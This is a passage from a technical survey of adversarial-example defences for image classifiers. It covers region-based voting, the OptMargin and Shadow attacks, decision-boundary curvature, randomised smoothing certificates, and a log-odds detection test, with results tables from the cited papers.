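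The idea came from a measurement on one handwritten digit. Cao and Gong picked a 0 at random from the MNIST test images and turned it into each of the other nine digits with three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which respectively minimise the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the number of changed pixels. They then drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube around the original and around each of the 27 adversarial examples. Each hypercube is the set of all valid images in which no pixel differs from the centre image by more than r = 0.3. The network labelled almost all the points around the original as 0. It also labelled most of the points around most of the adversarial examples as 0, so random noise tended to undo the attack.

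This noise is large compared with the attack. A typical point in the hypercube is at an L2 distance of almost 5 from the centre, while the L2 attack moved digits by 2.01 on average in Cao and Gong's later tests. The samples therefore cover a much wider neighbourhood than the path between the original and the adversarial example.

### Region-based classification

The defence draws 1,000 points from the hypercube around each input and returns the label that the network gives to the most points. Its one important setting is r, which controls the size of the hypercube. If r is too small, the region around an adversarial example contains too few points with the right label, and if it is too large, the vote starts to misclassify natural images. Cao and Gong chose r using 5,000 clean images and no adversarial ones, because a defender may not know which attack to expect. They started at 0, raised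 r in steps of 0.01, and kept the last value at which the vote was at least as accurate as the network alone. They wanted the largest such r so that an attacker would have to move an input as far as possible past the boundary.

This gave r = 0.3 on MNIST and r = 0.02, about five brightness steps out of 255, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, whereas retraining the CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool examples lowered its accuracy to 88.1%. The vote needs no retraining, so a defender can add it to an existing network, but each classification takes 1,000 evaluations of that network instead of one.

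Cao and Gong attacked 100 images from each dataset. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and they tried all nine for each image. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts, so only one of the nine attempts has to work. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the vote. Without the vote, every Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a much simpler attack that takes a single step, changing every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

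| Attack | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 19% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest pixels | 19.1% | 6.3% | 95% | 41% |
| FGSM | 11% | 50% | 80% | 100% |

Cao and Gong emphasised their results against targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which had success rates below 20% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. The untargeted results are much less impressive. On CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded against the vote on every image with an average L-infinity change of 0.0079, compared with 0.0065 for the unprotected network. Both changes are about two brightness steps, far too small to see.

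The vote thus did best against the attacks that make the smallest changes. Cao and Gong suggested that examples with larger perturbations tend to lie farther from the boundary, where the noise is less likely to undo them. They tested this with an adaptive attack that takes an ordinary adversarial example x′ and moves it farther along the same line:

x″ = x + (1 + α)(x′ − x),

with any pixel that leaves the valid range set to the nearest valid value. On MNIST, the best version succeeded 64% of the time, at α = 1, which doubles the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 the best version reached 85% at α = 1.8. Larger values of α made the attack worse, because the input passed right through the target class and into another one.

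Cao and Gong cited these results as evidence that the vote resists attackers who adapt to it, but another experiment in the same paper defeated it. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, run with a higher confidence setting κ, succeeded against the vote on 100% of attempts on both datasets. Its perturbations were 70% larger on MNIST and 100% larger on CIFAR-10 than at κ = 0. When Cao and Gong kept the smallest perturbation that worked for each image, the increases fell to 32% and 44%. The κ attack does better than scaling because it keeps correcting its direction as it moves further past the boundary, whereas the scaled attack follows a straight line.

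Cao and Gong pointed out that some of the high-confidence MNIST examples no longer looked like the original digit to a person, so the true success rate was lower than 100%. This objection does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the mean L2 perturbation was 0.26, little more than the effect of changing every pixel value by one brightness step.

### What a successful vote implies about the boundary

On a flat boundary, a vote should not work at all. In the earlier worked example, 54% of the noisy copies of the point just past the boundary kept the wrong label, so a vote would also return the wrong label. Changing the noise level does not help, because if a noise vector v carries the input back across a flat boundary, the opposite vector −v carries it deeper into the wrong region, and a symmetric region contains both. At least half of the noisy copies therefore keep the wrong label, however close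 the input is to the boundary, and the vote always agrees with the plain classifier.

When a vote over a symmetric region around x′ restores the right label, the wrong class must fill less than half of that region, so for some noise vectors v, both x′ + v and x′ − v fall outside the wrong class. This can happen if the wrong class's region is thin, with a second boundary close behind the first, or if the boundary curves around x′, so that the wrong class forms a bulge or pocket inside the right one.

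In high dimensions, a very slight curve in the boundary is enough for the vote to return the right label. Suppose the wrong region is a ball of radius 10.8 and x′ is just inside its surface. On CIFAR-10, noise with r = 0.02 has a typical L2 length of 0.64, and nearly all of it is parallel to the surface at x′. Moving a distance s in a parallel direction from the surface of a ball of radius R ends about s²/(2R) outside the ball, which here is 0.019. The component of the noise perpendicular to the surface has a standard deviation of only 0.0115, so it brings the point back into the ball only about 5% of the time, and the other 95% of the votes go to the right label. Yet the ball's radius is more than fifty times the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation of 0.19, so the boundary would look straight in a two-dimensional plot of the area around x′.

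By the same arithmetic, an attacker in this example wins a majority by going slightly more than 0.019 past the boundary, which takes about 10% more perturbation. If the boundary bends by different amounts in different directions, the average curvature replaces 1/R. The more strongly the boundary curves, the further past it the attacker must go.

The argument is weaker for MNIST, because the region there is not symmetric. Most pixels are black, with a value of 0, so noise can only brighten them. On average, it makes the background about 0.15 brighter. If 80% of the 784 pixels are black, this shift alone has an L2 length of about 3.8, nearly twice that of the attack, and it might move an input back across a flat boundary. This problem affects the CIFAR-10 evidence less, because r is much smaller and fewer pixels are close to the limits.

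Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature directly. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, they found the nearest point on the boundary and computed how the boundary bent there in every direction. It was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The curvature was also lopsided. Around a natural image its average was negative, which means that the boundary tended to bulge towards the image. Around an adversarial example just across the boundary, the average was positive, as it should be inside such a bulge. The sign alone identified between 93% and 97% of images correctly. (One table in the paper prints the signs the other way round from the text, but the separation is the same.)

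They also found that different images shared many of the strongly curved directions. They collected 200 of these directions from a batch of training images. On one network, the part of an adversarial perturbation within these directions had 64% of the perturbation's full length, compared with 25% for random noise. Noise confined to these directions changed the network's labels much more often than noise that avoided them. An attack can therefore use a small set of sensitive directions that random noise mostly misses.

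Fawzi and colleagues based a defence on the sign of the curvature. The defence estimates the average curvature from second derivatives of the logits along random directions, flags the input if the estimate is above a threshold, and returns the class whose boundary curves most strongly around it. They tested it with DeepFool examples on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On one network, GoogLeNet, detection was more than 95% accurate with the best threshold. The defence restored the correct label for 92%, 88% and 74% of the adversarial examples on the three networks. Like the vote, it is weaker against larger perturbations. Detection got worse when they multiplied the perturbations by 2 and then by 5, because the curvature at a deeper point no longer describes the boundary that the attack crossed.

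### OptMargin: an attack on the vote

Cao and Gong's attackers had worked only on the plain network, because a vote has no usable gradient. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the vote with a small, fixed set of noisy copies that an attacker can differentiate. Their attack, OptMargin, searches for the input x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ_1(x′) + … + ℓ_20(x′) ),

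where each ℓ_i is the Carlini-Wagner penalty for one shifted copy of the input:

ℓ_i(x′) = max( Z_y(x′ + v_i) − max over j ≠ y of Z_j(x′ + v_i), −κ ).

Here y is the correct class, and Z again stands for the logits. He and colleagues set κ to 0, so each penalty drops to zero as soon as its copy crosses the boundary. The first 19 shifts v_i are random orthogonal vectors of equal length, and the last is zero, so that the input also fools the network without noise. The shifts stay the same throughout the search, as the dropout patterns did in Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector.

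He and colleagues used 19 shifts to represent all the noise that a defender might draw. They chose the shifts so that a random perturbation would be likely to fall in the region between them, and made them longer than the defender's noise, by a factor of about 1.7 on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. An input that keeps its wrong label under 19 arbitrary shifts of that length will probably keep it under most shorter ones.

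He and colleagues measured perturbations by their root-mean-square (RMS) size, the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 for MNIST and from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. The vote in these tests used 100 noisy copies, with the values of r that Cao and Gong had chosen.

| Attack | MNIST, RMS change | MNIST, accuracy of the vote | CIFAR-10, RMS change | CIFAR-10, accuracy of the vote |
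|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 0 | 93% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 0.214 | not tested | 2.86 | not tested |
| FGSM | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

The vote restored the right label for 71% of the basic Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that those examples were in thin or curved parts of the wrong region. OptMargin reduced the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% with perturbations only 37% larger than the basic attack's. On MNIST, the perturbations had to be more than twice as large and were visible, though the original digit was still clear. Combining the vote with a network trained on PGD examples did not help much, as accuracy under OptMargin was still only 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. In a smaller test on ImageNet, OptMargin lowered the vote's accuracy from 66%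 to 16%.

He and colleagues contrasted these perturbations with the much larger ones at κ = 40, but an attacker need not set κ that high. In Cao and Gong's tests, an untargeted attacker who chose the best κ for each image defeated the vote on every MNIST digit with only 17% more perturbation than the plain network required. The corresponding figure on CIFAR-10 was about 70%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks, but OptMargin seems to have needed smaller perturbations than this attack on CIFAR-10, though not on MNIST. Both attacks defeated the vote on CIFAR-10 with perturbations that a person could hardly notice.

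OptMargin took up to 8 minutes per image on a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card. Each step of its search requires 20 copies of the input, while the defender must classify 100 copies per query, or 1,000 in Cao and Gong's version. Adding samples to the vote would therefore slow the defender without forcing the attacker to use more copies.

### Boundary profiles in many directions

OptMargin makes an input stable within the region where the defender votes but does not control what lies beyond it, so He and colleagues proposed looking farther out. They moved from an input in a straight line in a random direction until the network's label changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. Repeating this in many directions produces a boundary profile, a list of distances and neighbouring classes. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 random directions at right angles to one another, out of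 a possible 3,072. For MNIST, they used 784 directions and searched each one both ways.

A boundary profile contains different information from the margin. If a flat boundary is at distance m, half of all lines in random directions lead away from it and never meet it. The others meet it at a distance of m divided by the cosine of the angle between the line and the shortest path. In 3,072 dimensions this cosine is typically about 1/55, so a margin of 0.2 corresponds to a distance of about 11. The profile is also too coarse to show the margin, because the search on CIFAR-10 advanced in steps of 2 RMS units, each longer than the average OptMargin perturbation.

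The profiles of the three attacks differed. Around basic Carlini-Wagner examples, most lines soon reached a boundary, and the class on the other side was usually the original one, which is why the vote can correct these examples. OptMargin and FGSM examples had more room around them, though still less than natural images. On MNIST, OptMargin examples also had more varied neighbouring classes, so noise that changed the label was less likely to restore the right one. No single threshold on the smallest or the median distance could separate OptMargin examples from natural digits.

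He and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the whole profile. Its inputs were the distances, sorted from shortest to longest, and three "purity" scores, which give the share of directions that lead to the most common neighbouring class, to the two most common and to the three most common. They trained it on natural images and either basic Carlini-Wagner or OptMargin examples, then tested it on both attacks.

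| Classifier under attack | Attack used to train the detector | Natural images rejected | Basic examples missed | OptMargin examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | Basic | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Basic | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
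| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | Basic | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | OptMargin | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

A detector trained on OptMargin examples could detect both attacks, which shows that OptMargin leaves traces outside the region where the vote takes place. But detectors trained only on the basic attack missed between half and three-quarters of the OptMargin examples in these tests. The designer therefore has to train on an attack at least as strong as the one the detector will face. The LID detector had the same problem when attackers raised κ. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a test set of only about 100 natural and 100 adversarial images, so small differences between them mean little.

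FGSM examples were harder to detect, even when He and colleagues trained the detector on them. On MNIST, the detector missed 12.8% of them and wrongly rejected 7.0% of natural images. These figures rose to 32.9% and 20.0% on CIFAR-10, and to 41% and 39% on ImageNet, which is not much better than chance. However, He and colleagues had only 350 training images for ImageNet and described those results as preliminary. FGSM is not designed to avoid detection, but its examples had larger perturbations than OptMargin's and were farther from the boundary. On ImageNet, the classes around them were also more like those around natural images.

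The profile was slow to compute. The slowest case, natural images on the CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, took about 70 seconds per image on the same graphics card that He and colleagues used for the attack. The search in each direction stops when it reaches a boundary, so it finishes quickly for basic adversarial examples and takes longest for inputs far from any boundary. Most inputs in practice are natural, so the search would usually be slow. A defender could use fewer directions or faster hardware, but would still need to evaluate the network many times for each direction.

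He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could create adversarial examples whose profiles match those of natural images. OptMargin did not test this, because it was designed to beat the vote and its objective had no term for the profile.

### Later measurements of boundary shape

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured how much noise an input can take before its label becomes unreliable. They defined an input's persistence as the largest σ such that, at every smaller noise level, at least 70% of copies with Gaussian noise added keep the input's label. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about 1.9 times the distance to it, so a path crossing the boundary would have the same persistence at equal distances before and after the crossing.

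On the ImageNet network VGG-16, natural pictures of goldfinches had an average persistence of 0.0146, about 13 times the 0.0011 average for adversarial versions of them. Bell and colleagues followed the straight path from one goldfinch to an adversarial example labelled "indigo bunting" and found that persistence dropped sharply around the decision boundary. They concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the natural image's class. Fawzi and colleagues had inferred the same shape from second derivatives, and it fits the explanation of why the vote works.

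These averages included PGD examples, which had a persistence of only 0.0012. PGD does not stop at the boundary, but its examples were still fragile on this network. He and colleagues had found FGSM examples on ImageNet to be much more stable. The results are not directly comparable, because Bell and colleagues used different networks, aimed for particular wrong classes and made smaller changes on average. Together they suggest that a large budget does not guarantee a stable adversarial example, and that an attacker who wants one should optimise for it, as OptMargin does.

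Bell and colleagues found the opposite pattern in single-layer MNIST networks, which can form only very simple boundaries. In the most heavily regularised of these, adversarial examples had an average persistence of 12.22, compared with 1.92 for natural digits. Fooling this network took perturbations more than twice as large as those that fooled the convolutional networks, and the altered digits ended up deep inside the wrong region. On the largest convolutional network, by contrast, the averages were 0.79 for natural digits and 0.09 for adversarial ones. The instability of adversarial examples therefore depends on the network, so a defender cannot assume it will occur.

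Even when noise removes the wrong label, it may not restore the right one. In the goldfinch example, "goldfinch" returned as the most common label only for a short range of noise levels before other classes replaced it. In some other examples, the original class never came back. A vote among 1,000 classes may therefore replace one wrong answer with another, although a label's instability under noise could still serve as a warning.

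Paiton and colleagues examined the shape of the region beyond the boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. On an ordinary network, an L2 step of 0.25 in the first direction left 1.9% of images correctly classified, and the same step in the tenth direction left 10.5%. Between these directions, the distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

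A "pocket" of the wrong class can therefore be wide in dozens of directions. The vote can still succeed, because 50 directions are a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space. A random noise vector's component in those directions has only about 13% of the vector's length, so the noise mostly moves the input in other directions, where the wrong region may be thin or curve away. Paiton and colleagues also found that the average curvature near natural images tended to be negative in ordinary networks, as Fawzi and colleagues had reported. This is useful confirmation, because they derived a new formula for curvature after finding fault with earlier ones. The projection that Fawzi and colleagues used to remove the direction across the boundary is correct only if the gradient has length 1.

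MNIST was again unusual. Most of the adversarial examples that Paiton and colleagues found there were in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limits of valid pixel values. These limits also affect He and colleagues' boundary profiles. Their 784 directions started at right angles to each other, but their code reset invalid pixel values to the nearest valid ones, which bends each direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure for 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still at right angles, and the angles between them were much smaller. The MNIST profiles therefore sample the surroundings of a digit less evenly than He and colleagues intended, which makes them a less reliable guide to the boundary's shape. This does not invalidate the detector's error rates, since the detector used the same procedure for natural and adversarial images.

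Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated the total size of the boundary instead of its distance from particular inputs. They sampled random points and used FGSM to check which were within a very small distance of the boundary. The share of such points is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area in the sampled part of the input space. Among convolutional networks trained with different settings, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate on new images, but for fully connected networks the relationship varied between datasets. The experiments did not compare natural inputs with adversarial ones, so they provide little evidence about whether a defender can tell the two apart.

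None of these studies tried to imitate a natural boundary profile, and He and colleagues' question still appears to be open. The closest published attempt may be Hosseini and colleagues' attack on a different noise-based detector. According to Bell and colleagues, noise moves the adversarial examples from this attack towards some other class instead of back to the true one. That would change the neighbouring classes in a profile, but not necessarily the distances. On ImageNet, the profile-based detector could barely distinguish natural profiles from those produced by FGSM, even though that attack ignored the detector. This gives some reason to think that full imitation is possible, at least for an attacker with a large enough budget.

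## From 2018: Turning the vote into a guarantee

Cao and Gong supported their vote by listing attacks that had failed against it, but this could not rule out a stronger attack, and OptMargin turned out to be one. From 2018, researchers proved a guarantee for a very similar vote, called randomised smoothing. If the defender adds Gaussian noise to an input and returns the most likely label, that label cannot change within a certain L2 distance of the input. The defender can compute this distance, called the certified radius, from the votes.

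In symbols, let f be any classifier, the base classifier, and let v be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + v) = c ).

### A first proof from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed their proof from the theory of publishing statistics without exposing anyone in the data. A randomised computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, a perturbation of size up to L can change the average score of each class only within fixed limits:

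average score at x ≤ e^a · (average score at the perturbed input) + b,

where a and b are small constants that depend on L and the noise. At worst, an attacker lowers the top class as far as this inequality allows and raises the runner-up as far as it allows. If the top class still leads after both changes, no perturbation of size L can alter the label.

Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet. It certified about 60% accuracy against L2 perturbations of up to 0.1, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues proved a larger radius later in 2018, but both bounds were loose, meaning the smoothed classifier was always more robust than either bound guaranteed.

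### The radius and why it holds

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius for Gaussian noise. Suppose f gives the noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B at most 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. For the same noise and the same votes, the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues gives about 0.2 at best.

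The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker moves x, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The defender knows only that f assigns 90% of the original cloud to A, so the proof has to allow for the worst f that fits this fact. Such an f would place its 10% of B where the move does most damage, at the points that become most common in the shifted cloud relative to the original one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move, and it grows with that distance. The worst f therefore assigns to B everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. (This is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.)

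The worst f has a flat boundary, so after a move of length d it still assigns a share Φ(1.28 − d/σ) of the cloud to A. This share is 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to one half at d = 0.64. Any other f with the same p_A assigns at least as large a share to A.

The argument uses no information about f except the two probabilities, so it applies to a network of any size or design. No one can improve the formula without more information about f, because for every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed label changes.

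If the boundary of f is flat, f is the worst case and R equals the true margin. In the earlier worked example, the input (3, 1) had a margin of 1.6, and noise with σ = 1 left its label unchanged with probability Φ(1.6), or 94.5%. The formula then gives R = 1.6. With σ = 0.5, the label stays the same 99.93% of the time, and R is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. If the boundary is curved, f and g can disagree. R is then a lower bound on the distance to the boundary of g, and that distance may be much larger than R. Cohen and colleagues gave an example in which g returns the same label everywhere but the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

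The theorem distinguishes randomised smoothing from Cao and Gong's vote. It covers every perturbation shorter than R, including any that a white-box attacker could find with a method not yet invented. An attacker who raises κ or runs OptMargin must still move the input by at least R to change the prediction.

### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it:

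1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, chosen so that the true value is at least this high with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit), which assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival class.

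If 90% of the 100,000 copies receive the label A, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 1,000 copies, the radius would be roughly 0.55. The number of samples also caps the radius. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, however far the input is from the boundary. With 10,000 copies, the cap is 3.2σ.

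The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the defender's own random draw was misleading, and a better attack does not increase it.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, as *RRISE* (2026) notes, the 50,000 images of the usual ImageNet test need more than 1,500 hours. A defender who wants only the label needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker may also be able to force an abstention by moving an input less than R, to a point where two classes split the votes almost evenly.

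### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if that classifier can recognise noisy pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured this on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. At a radius of 0.5, standard smoothing certified 0.2% of images when the network had trained only on clean pictures, and 45.4% when it had trained on noisy ones. Smoothing therefore lacks one attraction of Cao and Gong's vote, which a defender could simply add to an existing network.

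Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) restored much of that convenience in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and then gave the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. Using models that others had already trained, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

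Denoisers introduce small errors when they reconstruct an image, and these errors can mislead a classifier trained only on real photographs. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise whose reconstruction would mislead the classifier most, and trained the classifier on those reconstructions.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy because the added noise makes the picture harder to recognise. In the paper's tests of the diffusion method on ImageNet, σ = 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 2.0, while σ = 1.0 certified 47.8% at 0.5 and 24.0% at 2.0. The proof still works when σ varies between inputs if the choice of σ is itself certified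 to stay the same near each input. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the choice of σ and for the classification.

Instead of sampling, one can build a network whose outputs provably cannot change faster than its input, so that the logit gap does give a useful margin. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did this with a network of 2 billion parameters. Its certificates hold with certainty rather than 99.9% confidence, and they require no noisy copies of the input.

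The table lists selected certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, by L2 radius. A dash means only that the selection has no figure for that radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 71 | 74 | 60.6 | – |
| 1.0 | 37 | – | 64 | 48.0 | 22.4 |
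| 1.5 | – | – | 56 | 33.6 | – |
| 2.0 | 19 | – | 40 | 17.0 | – |
| 3.0 | 12 | – | 29 | – | – |

The figures of Hedayatnia and colleagues appear to be the highest for 2025 and 2026, but they come from only 100 images, so the 74% could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. This makes the improvement over 2022 at a radius of 0.5 uncertain, but the improvement over 2019 is clear, especially at larger radii. Sun and colleagues' system gives reasonable results at all radii for about 60% more computation, but it did not beat the best fixed σ at any of them.

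Lin and colleagues also proposed a faster method, and reported 58.2% at a radius of 0.5 in about 11 seconds per image, without training on noise. It replaces most of the network's computation on the noisy copies with a linear approximation, and its confidence limit accounts for sampling error but not for the error of that approximation. If the network curves away from the approximation, the true p_A can be lower than the limit. These figures are estimates of a radius and should not be ranked with the sampled certificates.

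### Small radii and the L-infinity norm

Within an L2 radius of 1.0, an attacker can change a single pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each. Rotating a picture slightly or putting a sticker on the object usually changes it by far more than this radius, and the certificate then offers no protection.

The guarantee is weaker still when the attacker's budget is measured in the L-infinity norm. An attacker who changes all d values of an image by ε produces an L2 change of ε√d, so a certified L2 radius of R covers L-infinity changes only up to R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the radius of 0.64 from the worked case covers changes of about 3 brightness steps. For a standard ImageNet input, with 224 by 224 pixels and 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than half a step, which is smaller than any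 change an ordinary image file can store. Even a radius of 3.0, the largest in the table, covers only about 2 steps.

A different kind of noise would not solve this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that guarantees L-infinity robustness for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows like ε√d on 99% of the pixels. For a budget of 4 brightness steps on an ImageNet input, and ignoring constant factors, this is six times the full range from black to white. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) similarly shows that if the defender uses only the class probabilities under noise, no other distribution scales better with dimension than Gaussian noise. A defender could do better by collecting more information about the base classifier.

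Cohen and colleagues had noted that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, so σ and R can grow with resolution. The results of Hedayatnia and colleagues give this some support. At a radius of 1.0, they certified 64% of ImageNet images and 47% of CIFAR-10 images, though with a much stronger classifier for ImageNet. But the radius on ImageNet would have to be seven times as large as on CIFAR-10 to give the same L-infinity protection.

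### Large certificates for tampered images

A detector that accepts inputs with a large certified radius would catch an adversarial example just across the boundary, which gets a small radius or none, but it can miss one that lies farther across. In the flat-boundary example, the mirror image has the wrong label but the same certified radius as the original, 1.6.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced such inputs for real smoothed classifiers. Their Shadow Attack puts no limit on the L2 size of the perturbation δ. It minimises

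(average loss for a chosen wrong label over 400 noisy copies) + λ_1 · (overall colour change) + λ_2 · (roughness of δ) + λ_3 · (difference between the colour channels of δ).

The first term makes the classifier give the noisy copies the same wrong label, which produces a large certificate. The other three favour smooth changes that lighten or darken parts of the picture without altering its colours, because people notice these less than speckles of the same L2 size. In one case, the smoothed classifier labelled a photograph of a black swan "hook" with a large certified radius. When the attack could perturb the colour channels separately, it succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier had not abstained.

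| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that the tampered images had larger radii on average than natural ones. This is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at the lowest noise level, and only barely. They tried 10 of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, so an attacker who tried more might do better. Even with the smaller ImageNet radii, a detector with a threshold low enough to accept most natural images would also accept many of the tampered ones.

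The theorem still holds. A certificate of 0.65 means that every input within 0.65 of the tampered image gets the same wrong label, and the original picture is farther away than that. Two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so the attacker must move an input by at least the sum of the two radii. For average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, this is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, is about 5 brightness steps per value, which is easy to overlook if the change is smooth.

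If a defender has good reason to believe that the attacker's budget is smaller than R, they can still conclude from a certificate that any tampering did not change the label, because the original input lies within the certified region. They cannot conclude that no tampering took place or that the label is correct.

Certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) introduced an attack that uses them to look for small adversarial examples. A certified radius guarantees that there are none within that distance of the input, so the attack can skip that region. The attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

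## 2019: Testing how class scores move under noise

Cao and Gong's vote and randomised smoothing both count how many noisy copies of an input are assigned to each class, so they ignore any effect of the noise on the logits that doesn't change the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used these effects to detect adversarial examples. They added noise to an input and measured whether the logits drifted towards one particular class other than the predicted one. They expected little drift for a natural image but a drift back towards the true class for an adversarial example, which would reveal both the attack and the correct label.

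This drift can occur even when a vote fails to pick the true class. When Roth and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, the true class gained probability faster than the strongest competing class but never became the most probable.

### The log-odds test

Let y be the class that the classifier predicts for an input x, and let z be any other class. The log-odds of z against y are the difference between their logits:

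D_z(x) = Z_z(x) − Z_y(x).

This difference is negative, because the predicted class has the largest logit. The defender adds many random noise vectors v to the input and computes the average change:

G_z(x) = average over v of [ D_z(x + v) − D_z(x) ].

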